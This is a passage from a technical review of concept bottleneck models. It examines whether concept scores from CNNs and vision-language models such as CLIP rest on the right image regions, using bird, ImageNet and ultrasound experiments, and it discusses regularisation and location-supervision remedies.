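
The probe's accuracy falls from 72% to 43% when 33-pixel patches replace the whole image, and falls further as the patches shrink. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in ResNet50's concept scores comes from visual context beyond a local patch.

Context outside a patch may still lie within the part that the concept describes, though. In a photograph cropped to the bird, a wing can be much wider than 33 pixels. A predictor that looks only at the wing may need to see most of it to judge its shape or pattern, so small patches could hamper it too. The fall in concept accuracy is consistent with this. Saralajew and colleagues note that very small patches are too small to capture shapes, patterns and colours spread over several parts, and they don't recommend making the receptive field as small as possible.

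The probe's accuracy also depends on how well the scores match the class-level labels. If a predictor matched them perfectly, the probe could identify nearly every species, whatever evidence the predictor used. So when concept accuracy and probe accuracy fall together, some of the fall in probe accuracy may come from the predictor matching the labels less well. The experiment shows that predicting these labels accurately takes more than a small patch, but it can't establish how much of the missing information came from the right part of the bird.

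Concept accuracy is a poor measure for the two smallest patch sizes. Their accuracy is lower than that of a model that always predicts "absent", yet their AUCs of 80% and 74% show that the scores still contain information about the concepts.

Replacing ResNet50 with a BagNet may change more than the receptive field, and Saralajew and colleagues tested only some of the possible combinations of settings. They therefore treat the results as evidence about the mechanism, not as an exact measure of how much each cause contributes to the accuracy. The first problem affects the comparison among the three BagNets less than the comparison with ResNet50.

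An older experiment shows more directly that evidence from outside the bird can affect concept scores. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of the CUB photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. Each species had its own kind of background in training and a different one at test time. Robins, for example, might always appear against the sky in training and on grassy plains at test time. The CBMs' concept error was about 7% on the shuffled backgrounds, compared with about 3% on the original photographs. Koh and colleagues don't report the error for pasted birds on their training backgrounds, so the pasting itself may account for some of the increase.

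The CBMs nevertheless misidentified fewer birds than an ordinary classifier trained without concepts (48% to 50%, compared with 63%). Koh and colleagues explain that several species share each concept, so each concept appears against several backgrounds in training and is less closely tied to any one of them. Sharing concepts between species therefore gives some protection against false cues, even with class-level labels, but less against the lookup, which works with any cue to the species that still holds at test time.

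### Adding the label loss

Saralajew and colleagues also trained the 33-pixel model jointly, so that both losses affected its scores. The probe's accuracy rose from 43% to 55%, while concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6% and the AUC from 83% to 72%.

The joint model's scores therefore match the species lists less well but separate the species better. Scores trained without the label loss could reveal the species by reproducing its list, but adding that loss lets them move towards any pattern that distinguishes species, whether or not the pattern fits the concept names.

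The size of the trade-off between concept accuracy and species accuracy probably depends on the network and on how heavily training weights the concept loss. In Koh and colleagues' experiments with whole-image features, the joint CBM identified species more accurately than the independent one and also had a slightly lower concept error. A network limited to small patches has less information, so it may have to give up some concept accuracy to improve species accuracy.

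Species information might also enter through the length of the feature vector. An ordinary concept score grows with both this length and how well the vector's direction fits the concept, so a long vector can push many scores to their limits at once. In one CBM, vector length had a correlation of 0.575 with the number of these extreme scores. When Saralajew and colleagues removed all effects of length, the extreme scores disappeared, but species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%.

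They read this as a sign that magnitude carries species information. However, removing magnitude also confines the scores to a narrow range, which could make the model harder to train. Magnitude can't be essential for identifying species, because the ResNet50 model in the table scores concepts by direction alone and its scores still reveal the species in 72% of photographs.

### Why the head stands in for the rest of the bird

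The probe for the model with 33-pixel patches and no label loss reached 43%, close to the reference of 37%. By that measure, the scores contain about as much species information as the workers' answers. But a test of location shows that much of the information in the scores comes from the wrong part of the bird.

Each score in this model comes from a single patch, so Saralajew and colleagues could measure how often the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the annotated point for the right part. They counted only concepts that the model correctly predicted as present, where the part was visible and the worker was reasonably certain. This left around 68,000 image-concept pairs for the model trained on class-level labels and 77,000 for the same design trained on instance-level labels.

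| Part named by the concept | Class-level labels | Instance-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |

With class-level labels, the patch was in the right place for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. Part of this gap would exist even for a predictor that used the right parts. The head is compact, so a patch almost anywhere on it is close to the right point, while a patch on the far end of a wing can be on the right part but too far from the point to count.

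Comparing the two kinds of label is more informative because the network design and the test are the same. With instance-level labels, the share rose from 18% to 46% for body concepts and from 21% to 39% for wing concepts, but fell from 80% to 59% for head concepts. The labels therefore changed which patches the model used, although neither model received part locations in training.

The published patches and the occlusion test both suggest that the evidence came from the head, though a low share for the body doesn't show this by itself. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the head acts as a proxy for the other parts. Any feature that identifies the species also predicts its whole list of concepts, and a bird's head identifies the species particularly well.

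*Bagging Regional Classification Activation Maps for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2022) tries to outline objects using classifiers trained only on class labels. In its examples, maps from ordinary classifiers also tend to highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, which for a bird is the head. The examples are selected, but the classifiers had no concept labels, so the preference for the head doesn't seem to be peculiar to CBMs.

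Visibility may also matter. Workers marked wing and tail attributes as not visible especially often, so a predictor cannot reliably get the colour of these parts from the parts themselves. If the head is visible in most photographs, a predictor can use it to score tail colour confidently even when a branch hides the tail, which is what training on class-level labels rewards.

A local patch can therefore be enough to recognise a species, so the "grey tail" detector needs only to respond to the heads of grey-tailed species. Restricting the receptive field limits where the evidence for a score can come from, but the training labels still determine which of the available patches the model uses.

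### What labels for each photograph change

Instance-level labels reduce the reliance on the head without removing it. With these labels, the model chose the right patch in only 8% of cases for tail concepts and 4% for leg concepts. A circle with a radius of 34 pixels covers about 7% of the image, so a patch chosen at random would do about as well on tails. Under class-level labels, the figure for tails was 1%, well below chance, which suggests that those patches were consistently elsewhere. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that tails and legs are hard to localise on the model's coarse grid because they are small and far from the centre of the bird.

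A stricter test produced a smaller improvement. It used pairs of concepts that share a description but name different parts, such as a grey back and a grey tail, and checked whether the patch was closer to the right part than to the other one. The model trained on class-level labels was right in 51.9% of cases and the one trained on instance-level labels in 56.9%, where chance is 50%. Both tests leave out cases in which the model wrongly detected a concept.

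Instance-level labels also lower the measured performance. The patch-based model trained on them had a concept accuracy of 74.8% against those labels, and the probe identified only 25% of the species from its scores. The ordinary CBM's species accuracy fell from 73% to 58%. Some of this loss occurs because the models can no longer get concepts right by reproducing a species-wide list, and some comes from the workers' mistakes, which make any concept harder to learn. The two causes are hard to separate in CUB because only one worker labelled each photograph.

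These drawbacks help explain why class-level labels are still standard practice. Majority voting removes many mistakes and greatly improves species accuracy, which papers usually use to compare models. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses the same 112 class-level concepts on CUB, and also uses class-level labels on AwA2, a set of animal photographs with 85 attributes.

One of that paper's experiments uses only nine of the AwA2 attributes, including "fierce" and "solitary". A photograph of a resting tiger can show its stripes, but not that tigers usually live alone. A model can predict a label like "solitary" accurately only by recognising the animal, or at least the kind of animal, and associating it with that label.

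Saralajew and colleagues studied only CUB, so their figures may not apply to other datasets. However, the playing-card experiments in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* suggest that the same mechanism occurs outside CUB. In the version with only six hands, the score for the four of clubs could be used to predict accurately whether the six and nine of diamonds were present. Those two cards appear only in the flush, which doesn't contain the four of clubs, so the score must have differed between hands that lacked the card.

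Class-level labels can turn a concept predictor into a class recogniser even when every label is accurate, as happened with the cards. Correcting CUB's labels for hidden tails and white-bellied terns would remove one reason for the predictor to rely on the species, but the remaining concepts would still appear together in almost every photograph of a species.

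## Do concept scores taken from vision–language models rest on the right evidence?

Labelling concepts by hand is expensive, and most image collections have no concept labels. Many newer CBMs therefore get their concept scores from a vision–language model, a network trained on images paired with text. This could avoid the problem with CUB's species-wide lists, because the model scores each photograph separately. But in tests of CLIP, the model most of these CBMs use, the scores depended far more on the kind of bird in the photograph than on whether the named part was visible.

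### Concept scores without human labels

CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a vector, and a text encoder, which does the same for a phrase. OpenAI trained the two together on images and their captions, so that an image's vector points in a similar direction to the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. The score of image $I$ for text $T$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

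$$S(I,T) = \frac{v_I \cdot v_T}{\|v_I\|\,\|v_T\|}$$

A label-free CBM uses these scores as training labels. For bird photographs, building one takes four steps:

1. A language model such as GPT-3 lists features that help to recognise each species, and a filter removes unsuitable ones.
2. CLIP scores every training photograph against every phrase on the list.
3. A linear layer on top of a frozen, pretrained backbone learns to reproduce those scores. Implementations often standardise and cube the values first, so that weak matches count for little.
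4. A sparse linear label predictor, which ignores most concepts for any one species, learns to name the species from the layer's outputs.

VLG-CBM changes the second step by using Grounding DINO, an object detector that accepts text. It labels a concept as present if the detector draws a box for it with enough confidence. LaBo skips the third step and passes CLIP's scores straight to the label predictor.

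A post-hoc CBM starts from a trained network and leaves it unchanged. For each concept $k$, it uses a direction $d_k$ in the space of the network's activations $f(x)$, and the concept score is $d_k \cdot f(x)$. To find the direction for "striped", one can take pictures with and without stripes from another dataset and fit a linear classifier to separate them. If the network is CLIP's image encoder, the text vector for "striped" can serve as the direction, without example pictures. A sparse label predictor then learns from the scores as before.

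### One vector for the whole photograph

Suppose the concept list includes "long tail with white stripes", and a photograph shows a bird of a species with such a tail, but a branch hides the tail. CLIP can still give the phrase a high score, because it compares the phrase with a single vector for the whole photograph.

CLIP's image encoder is usually a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and gathers information from them through components called attention heads. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, write its score as a sum:

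$$S(I,T) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} A_{i,l,h}(T) + \epsilon$$

Here $A_{i,l,h}(T)$ is the contribution of patch $i$ through head $h$ in layer $l$, and $\epsilon$ collects the remaining terms. The sum includes every patch, even those that don't show the part named in the text. For example, a visible tail might contribute 0.08, the head 0.07 and everything else 0.10, for a total of 0.25. In a closer photograph with the tail behind a branch, the head might contribute 0.13 and everything else 0.12, which also makes 0.25, so we couldn't tell from the score which photograph shows the tail.

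CLIP's training does little to make it distinguish a bird's parts, because any feature that reveals the species helps match a picture to a caption naming that species. Examples in *Improving Concept Alignment in Vision-Language Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) suggest that CLIP can also assign a colour to the wrong part. For one bird, CLIP scored "orange upper tail" at 0.285, "orange breast" at 0.282 and "orange wing" at 0.247, while the paper's own model gave a high score to "black upper tail".

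Concept scores from vision–language models can have three faults. The concept label may be wrong, as when CLIP gives a plain-tailed bird a high score for a striped tail. The score may be right for the wrong reason, as when the tail is striped and visible but the score comes from the head. Or the direction may not measure the named concept, as when "long tail with white stripes" responds to any black-and-white plumage. Comparing scores with human labels can reveal the first fault but can miss the other two if the dataset has few birds that would expose them.

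### CLIP's scores when the part is missing

Kazmierczak and colleagues tested whether CLIP's scores depend on the part itself or on the class that usually has it. They chose a concept typical of one class and absent from another, such as "long tail", which is typical of the orchard oriole but not found in the least auklet. They then compared the average CLIP scores of three groups of images: the first class with the concept visible, the first class without it, and the second class.

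They used ten such combinations each for CUB and ImageNet, and nine for MonumAI, a set of photographs of monuments in four architectural styles. For each combination, they drew random samples of images ten times. The failure rate is how often the images of the first class without the concept had a higher average score than those with it.

| Dataset | First class, concept visible | First class, concept missing | Second class | Failure rate |
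|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On CUB, the average score was 0.03 higher when the concept was missing, while changing the species lowered it by 2.88. If the scores were unrelated to whether the part is visible, we would expect a failure rate of 50%. The test compares group averages and sets no threshold for "present", so this rate doesn't mean that CLIP mislabels half of all images. But if the two groups have almost the same scores, any threshold will either accept many images without the concept or reject many with it.

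One weakness of the CUB result is that Kazmierczak and colleagues used an object detector, Grounding DINO, to decide which photographs showed the concept, because CUB has no outlines of the birds' parts. If the detector missed some long tails, the groups with and without the concept were more alike than they should have been. But the other two datasets have annotated parts, and their results are similar.

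Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that the images without the concept also include more close-ups, which tend to raise CLIP's scores. CLIP may therefore respond to a visible tail somewhat more than the averages suggest. This makes little difference to a user, because a high score could still mean either that the tail is visible or that the bird is close to the camera.

*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In its maps of an indigo bunting, "a blue-gray body" highlights the bird, while "a red face", which the bird doesn't have, matches almost nothing. This is evidence that the score comes from the bird and not the background. But the body covers most of the bird, so this example doesn't show that the score for a tail concept comes from the tail.

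### Separating the part from its context

To reduce these errors, Kazmierczak and colleagues developed CHILI, which keeps the contributions of attention heads that tend to highlight the right place. It needs a set of images in which someone has outlined the concepts. For each head, it compares the patches that contribute most to the score with the outline, using their intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the area they cover together. The head's weight is the average over these images of

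$$1 - e^{-\alpha\,\text{IoU}}$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly the weight rises. With $\alpha = 5$, a head with an IoU of 0.4 on every image gets a weight of 0.86, and one with an IoU of 0.05 gets 0.22. CHILI multiplies each head's contributions by its weight to get an "object" score and treats the rest as context. Before this, it smooths the maps to remove isolated patches with very high values, in which vision transformers tend to store information about the whole image.

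CHILI improves on CLIP's raw concept scores by a small amount. CLIP's raw score separated images of the same class with and without the concept with an AUC of 0.485 on CUB, 0.495 on ImageNet and 0.550 on MonumAI, where chance is 0.5. CHILI raised these to 0.533, 0.596 and 0.587. Its maps also matched the outlines of concepts on ImageNet slightly better, with an average IoU of 47.7% instead of 46.2%.

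One reason may be that CHILI assigns weights to heads, not to places in the new image. A head that usually highlights tails keeps its high weight when a branch hides the tail, and whatever it picks up elsewhere still counts towards the object score. A patch's contribution also includes information from other patches, which earlier layers have mixed in. Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not account for such indirect effects.

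A CBM identified the CUB species correctly 64.9% of the time with CHILI's scores and 65.1% with CLIP's raw scores. Kazmierczak and colleagues take the small loss as a sign that evidence from the object dominates on this dataset. But a score with an AUC of 0.533 is barely better than chance at indicating whether the concept is visible. The similar accuracy could equally mean that the object scores still contain most of the information about the species.

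### Reading the deletion test

CLIP's errors matter for a label-free CBM only if the CBM's concept layer inherits them. When Jeon and colleagues blacked out the relevant part of the image, a label-free CBM kept 87% of its concept score on CUB, 94% on ImageNet animals and 81% on photographs of skin diseases.

These percentages make the model seem less sensitive than it is, because Jeon and colleagues first converted the raw scores to probabilities. On CUB, the probabilities fell by 0.110 on average, which implies a drop from about 0.86 to 0.75. Even a drop to 0.5, which represents complete uncertainty, would have left 58% of the original probability. The corresponding raw scores are about 1.8 and 1.1, a drop of roughly 40%.

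Blacking out the part therefore weakened the evidence considerably, but on average not enough to change the prediction from "present" to "absent". The test also doesn't show how much of the drop came from hiding that particular part.

Jeon and colleagues also found that a model that more often picks concepts present in the image doesn't always locate them better. On CUB, they took the concepts that contributed most to each species prediction and asked GPT-4o whether the image showed them. GPT-4o confirmed 45% of the concepts for the label-free CBM and 68% for VLG-CBM. But the highlighted area of the Grad-CAM map contained the right part in 65% of cases for the label-free CBM and 54% for VLG-CBM.

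### When the labels themselves are wrong

In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues compared human labels with those from CLIP, Grounding DINO and a small version of LLaVA, a language model that accepts images. They asked LLaVA whether each concept was present. The datasets were CUB, CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces) and Shapes3d (computer-generated scenes of coloured shapes). Precision is the share of concepts labelled present that are present, and recall is the share of present concepts that the model labels present.

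| Source of labels | CUB precision / recall | CelebA precision / recall | Shapes3d precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53% / 58% | 58% / 65% | 32% / 30% |
| Grounding DINO | 97% / 90% | 56% / 54% | 18% / 64% |
| LLaVA | 92% / 66% | 69% / 67% | 13% / 13% |

CLIP's figures may overstate its performance, because Debole and colleagues used human labels from part of the test set to choose its thresholds. All three models did poorly on Shapes3d, although its concepts are simple ones such as "red wall" and "blue object". Debole and colleagues suspect that the generated scenes differ too much from the models' training images.

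Grounding DINO's result on CUB is surprisingly good. If the 112 labels are the usual class-level ones, crowd workers who looked at the photographs agreed with only about 82% of them. A detector that relied only on the image should also differ from the class-level labels when a part is out of view or the bird is unusual for its species. Its close match with them may therefore mean that information about the species influenced its output. The same could be true of LLaVA, since its question template has a slot for the image's class.

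A CBM can predict species well even when its concept predictions are poor. On CUB, the label-free CBM had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.68 for species, close to the 0.69 of a CBM trained on human labels. But its concept AUC was only 0.25, compared with 0.91 for the other model. AUC usually means the area under the ROC curve, in which case 0.25 is worse than chance and would mean that the scores tend to rank images without a concept above images with it. The value would be less surprising if the curve plotted precision against recall, where chance depends on how common the concepts are. The gap between the two models is large in either case.

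The backbone helps to explain this. For CUB, all of these CBMs except LaBo used a backbone already trained to classify CUB's species. The CBM trained on human labels computes its concept scores from the backbone's 200 species outputs, which builds the species lookup into the model. LaBo, without this backbone, had an F1 score of only 0.27 for species.

Debole and colleagues also measured leakage by comparing how well predicted and true concepts identify the label. The label-free CBM's leakage was 0.64 on Shapes3d and 0.53 on CelebA, where 1 is the maximum, but only 0.01 on CUB. The low value on CUB is not reassuring, because CUB's class-level concept labels already identify the species almost perfectly and predicted concepts can hardly contain more information about it.

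### Directions that don't match their names

Some concepts name properties that a photograph can't show. Debole and colleagues found "a loud, harsh cry" and "a Mohs hardness of 10" among the concepts that language models had proposed for CUB in earlier work. A photograph contains no sound, so a useful score for a bird's cry must come from recognising the bird.

Even a sensible name may not fit its direction, and the accuracy of the final prediction won't reveal the mismatch. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, demonstrate this with random directions. Suppose a network's activations depend on only two numbers, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and two random "concepts" have the scores $c_1 = 2z_1 + z_2$ and $c_2 = z_1 - z_2$. A label predictor can recover both numbers:

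$$z_1 = \frac{c_1 + c_2}{3}, \qquad z_2 = \frac{c_1 - 2c_2}{3}$$

It can then classify the image exactly as the original network would, whatever $c_1$ and $c_2$ are called. This is true in general if the activations lie in a flat space of $m$ dimensions and there are at least $m$ random concepts. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy rose with the number of random directions, and CBMs with meaningful concept names were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size.

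To test the directions themselves, Schmalwasser and colleagues used Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each object has a known shape, colour and texture. They trained a label predictor on each model's concept scores and also applied the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts. If each score measures the concept it is named after, the correct rule should predict the class accurately. Chance accuracy is about 3%.

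| Concept labels used in training | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained predictor | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

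The trained predictor was almost perfect in every row because it could adapt to whatever the scores measured. With the correct rule, the model trained on Grounding DINO's labels was barely better than chance, even though its concept accuracy was 85%. Most concepts are probably absent from any one object, so a model can be right about many of them while missing the few that identify the class. According to Schmalwasser and colleagues, Grounding DINO rarely detected these concepts, probably because it was trained on natural photographs.

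The second row shows a problem with borrowing examples from another dataset. A direction for "striped" learned from abstract patterns may not pick out striped objects in the images of interest. Schmalwasser and colleagues estimate this risk by training a classifier on the network's activations to tell the two datasets apart. They use $2(1-2e)$ as the distance between the datasets, where $e$ is the classifier's error rate, so an error rate of 50% gives 0 and one of 5% gives 1.8. Across their four versions of Elements, this distance correlated with the concept errors at above 0.9. Computing the distance requires no concept labels for the new images.

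Random errors did little harm, while those of the vision–language models did a lot. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this with a condition for a linear concept layer. If $\tilde{c}(x)$ is the label from the model and $c^*(x)$ the true one, training on $\tilde{c}$ leads to the right solution only if, for every feature $f_j$,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\, f_j(x)\big] = 0$$

For the concept layer to learn the right evidence, the vision–language model's errors must be unrelated to anything the network can detect. If the model reports a boat whenever an image contains water, the layer will learn to detect water. If it reports a striped tail whenever it recognises a certain species, the layer will learn to recognise that species.

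Random flips don't strictly meet this condition, because they can only change a true "present" to "absent" or a true "absent" to "present". Flipping a quarter of the labels moves the ideal scores from 0 and 1 to 0.25 and 0.75. Both scores stay on the correct side of 0.5, which is enough to explain the 98% concept accuracy.

Schmalwasser and colleagues also suggest ranking label sources by how strongly their errors correlate with the network's features. The average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so Grounding DINO ranks first because its correlation is lowest. But under the correct rule, Grounding DINO's concepts did worst of the three and DINOv3's did best, so the ranking is a poor guide here.

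These tests don't check which part of the image a concept score is based on. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a concept layer faithful if it predicts the true concepts as accurately as possible on the images of interest. A layer that always inferred the tail's colour correctly from the head would meet that definition.

### Have newer models reduced these faults?

Grounding DINO and LLaVA, which are newer than CLIP, matched CUB's concept labels far better than CLIP did. LLaVA was also moderately better on faces, but neither model was clearly better on Shapes3d.

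There is less evidence that newer models produce directions that match the concepts they are named after. On Elements, a synthetic dataset, DINOv3 (released in 2025) reached 78% class accuracy under the correct rule, compared with 54% for CLIP. But this is only one dataset, and Grounding DINO, which is also newer than CLIP, did much worse.

None of these studies shows that a newer model makes scores depend more on the right part of the image. VLG-CBM's concepts were more often present in the image than the label-free CBM's, but its scores kept a slightly larger share of their value when the relevant part was blacked out. Kazmierczak and colleagues tested only CLIP and left models such as LLaVA to future work.

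The effect of model size is also unknown, because these studies don't compare small and large versions of the same model. Debole and colleagues expect that larger models such as Llama 3.2 Vision might label concepts better, but they didn't test them and note that the computation they require discourages their use in CBMs.

A larger model might reliably recognise when a tail is out of view, which would give each photograph its own accurate label. Training on those labels would no longer reward the concept layer for reporting hidden tails. But the layer could still use other parts of the bird when the tail was visible, as Saralajew and colleagues' model often did even after training on the workers' answers.

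## Do smaller networks, regularisation or location supervision help?

Even accurate labels for every photograph specify only whether a tail is grey, not which pixels a predictor should use to decide. Several groups have tried to make predictors use the right pixels while keeping the two stages of the CBM. Shallower networks have lower locality leakage on synthetic shapes, but no change to network size or training has made leakage low without reducing accuracy. An early experiment on handwritten digits showed that marking pixels as irrelevant during training can change what a network relies on. However, the studies that use location to train concept predictors have mostly measured accuracy or the position of a map.

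### Depth, width and number of parameters

Raman and colleagues trained convolutional concept predictors with three to seven layers on their synthetic shapes. After 50 passes through the training data, every network got all the concepts right. Locality leakage, the largest change in a concept's score that altering pixels outside its region can cause, was still at least 0.4 in every case. For seven-layer networks, it was above 0.9 on every version of the dataset. Adding random noise to the images didn't change the trend.

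The deeper networks also had more parameters and larger receptive fields, so Raman and colleagues trained two more sets of networks. One set kept the number of parameters constant by making the deeper networks narrower, and the other kept the receptive field constant. Seven-layer networks still had a leakage of 1.0 in both sets, which suggests that depth itself matters. However, the receptive field was held constant at the last convolutional layer. If later layers combine all positions, a concept score can still depend on the whole image, so this result leaves open whether restricting the evidence for each score would help.

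The pattern doesn't hold for multilayer perceptrons, networks in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. The table gives their mean leakage and its standard deviation.

| Layers | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.63 ± 0.32 | 0.80 ± 0.28 | 0.97 ± 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.59 ± 0.30 | 0.47 ± 0.08 | 0.57 ± 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.49 ± 0.40 | 0.74 ± 0.19 | 0.74 ± 0.09 |

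Here networks with three layers leaked less than those with one at every width. Raman and colleagues suggest that information fails to pass between narrow layers, but few of these differences are reliable, because each network was trained only three times and the deviations are large.

They attribute the advantage of small networks partly to less overfitting to false correlations. That doesn't explain the results on the shapes, because the shapes are independent of one another. Another possibility is that deep networks amplify small changes. If each layer magnified a change by a factor of 1.5, three layers would magnify it about 3 times and seven layers about 17 times. An optimiser could then change the deeper network's score more easily, even if that network normally used the right shape.

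### Stopping early, weight decay and adversarial training

Raman and colleagues also tried early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the data as closely as it can. Networks stopped early had lower accuracy and lower leakage, while those trained for 30 or more passes through the data had perfect concept accuracy and a leakage of at least 0.9.

Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the leakage of a seven-layer network to about 0.5 at the strongest setting, but accuracy also fell. As with CEM on the shapes, part of the improvement may reflect less extreme scores.

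With adversarial training, which adds inputs altered to make the network fail, leakage stayed between 0.6 and 0.9 across all depths. It was at least 0.8 for networks with six or seven layers, and for shallow networks it was higher than after ordinary training.

A direct connection from the image to the label, which earlier researchers had used to reduce concept leakage, didn't help either. Leakage remained near 1 in networks with five and seven layers. This is unsurprising, because the connection gives the label predictor another source of information but doesn't restrict the concept predictor.

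Raman and colleagues nevertheless recommend smaller networks where possible, along with more varied concept combinations and models such as CEMs and ProbCBMs. Their evidence for smaller networks comes only from leakage on synthetic shapes. The seven-layer CBM had the worst leakage of the models they compared, yet its scores changed much more when the concept's own shape was hidden than when another shape was. Raman and colleagues also note that small networks can't learn CUB or COCO, so the advice is hard to follow on photographs.

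The case for CEMs is even weaker. Their leakage was lower on the shapes, but on CUB their scores barely depended on the concept's region in masking tests by Raman and colleagues and, later, by Saralajew and colleagues.

### Penalising the use of irrelevant pixels

Weight decay and early stopping treat the pixels of the tail and the head alike. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead let a person mark the pixels that a classifier should not use. Their loss adds a penalty on the gradients at those pixels:

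$$L = L_Y + \lambda_1 \sum_n \sum_d \Big( A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log \hat{y}_{nk} \Big)^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i \theta_i^2$$

Here $L_Y$ is the usual classification loss, $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for image $n$, and the last term is weight decay. The mask $A_{nd}$ is 1 if pixel $d$ of image $n$ is irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Ross and colleagues chose to shrink irrelevant gradients rather than enlarge relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be. It may correctly be small when the image is far from a decision boundary.

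They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square revealed the digit, while in the test images it was random. Without the penalty, a network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, it matched the 96% test accuracy of the same network on digits without squares.

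This is good evidence that the network stopped relying on the squares, because the test changed the squares and didn't depend on a saliency map. A second experiment combined measurements of tumours with measurements of flowers that also predicted the label. After training with a penalty on the flower measurements, the network was almost as accurate without them as with them.

Both experiments used small networks and classified labels, not concepts, but the method carries over easily. For a yes-or-no concept with the score $g_j = 1/(1+e^{-z_j})$, the classes are "present" and "absent", and the gradient inside the penalty becomes

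$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\big[\log g_j + \log(1-g_j)\big] = (1-2g_j)\,\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial x_i}$$

For "grey tail", the mask would cover everything except the tail. If the score is 0.95, the factor in front of the gradient is −0.9, so the penalty still acts on almost the full gradient of $z_j$. A penalty on the gradient of the score itself would have a factor of $0.95 \times 0.05 \approx 0.05$ and would nearly vanish for confident predictions. The chosen penalty instead vanishes at a score of 0.5, where its factor is 0.

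The penalty also limits only the network's response to small changes around the training images. A network's "grey tail" score could be insensitive to slight changes in the head's colour but still change if the head were swapped for a different one. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients are only a first-order approximation of what a network does.

The weight $\lambda_1$ is hard to choose because the usual method of maximising accuracy on held-out images fails if those images contain the same false cue. On CUB, where labels are class-level, this method would select the value that best preserved the model's ability to infer concepts from the species. Ross and colleagues recommend raising $\lambda_1$ until the penalty and the classification loss are about equally large.

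They also propose a procedure that needs no masks. It trains a network, penalises the inputs with the largest gradients, and trains another network that has to use different evidence. A person then chooses among the resulting networks. On the digits, one repetition was enough to recover the normal accuracy, although some later networks used the squares again. For "grey tail", the second network might use the back instead of the head, so finding one that uses the tail could take several rounds.

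### Lesion outlines and concept maps

Recent work on location supervision for concept predictors often penalises a map instead of the pixel gradients. SketchXplain penalises Grad-CAM maps, while *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models for Trustworthy Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (Tonmoy, Che and colleagues, 2026) penalises the maps from which its model computes concept scores.

The images come with radiologists' outlines of each lesion, and the method uses these to assign each of the 16 concepts to a region. Concepts that describe the lesion's shape, margin or brightness pattern are assigned to a zone made by slightly enlarging the outline. Those that describe the enhancement or shadowing that can appear beneath the lesion are assigned to a band just below it. The network produces a 14 by 14 map for each concept, and the concept's score comes from the average of the quarter of cells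 with the highest values.

Let $A_k(p)$ be the activation for concept $k$ in cell $p$, and let $Z(p)$ be 1 inside the concept's zone and 0 outside it. With $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and $\mu_{\text{out}}$ as the mean activations inside and outside the zone, the two additional losses for each concept are

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max\big(0,\; 0.1 - (\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}})\big), \qquad L_{\text{mass}} = 1 - \frac{\sum_p A_k(p)\, Z(p)}{\sum_p A_k(p)}$$

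The first is positive unless the mean activation is at least 0.1 higher inside the zone than outside it. The second is the share of the activation that falls outside the zone. The table gives averages over five data splits.

| Measure | Ordinary CBM | With zone losses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of activation in the lesion zone | 0.149 | 0.815 |
| Share of maps that peak in the lesion zone | 0.211 | 0.915 |
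| Share of activation in the band below | 0.099 | 0.585 |
| Share of maps that peak in the band below | 0.091 | 0.661 |
| Concept AUC | 0.741 | 0.771 |
| Diagnosis AUC | 0.869 | 0.892 |

The AUC gains are small compared with the variation between splits, which had a standard deviation of 0.040 for the ordinary CBM's diagnosis AUC. The maps improved far more. But the share of activation in a zone equals $1 - L_{\text{mass}}$, so its improvement mainly shows that the network can also meet its training objective on new images.

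A network can meet this objective without using the right evidence. Suppose $\ell_p$ is high wherever there is a lesion, and $u$ is a number that depends on the whole image, such as a brightness typical of one scanner. A map with values $u \cdot \ell_p$ highlights only the lesion, but the size of those values depends on $u$. EfficientNet-B2, the network used here, could compute something like this because it has layers that rescale features using averages over the whole image. The map would then look right to a radiologist even if the score for "irregular shape" depended on the scanner.

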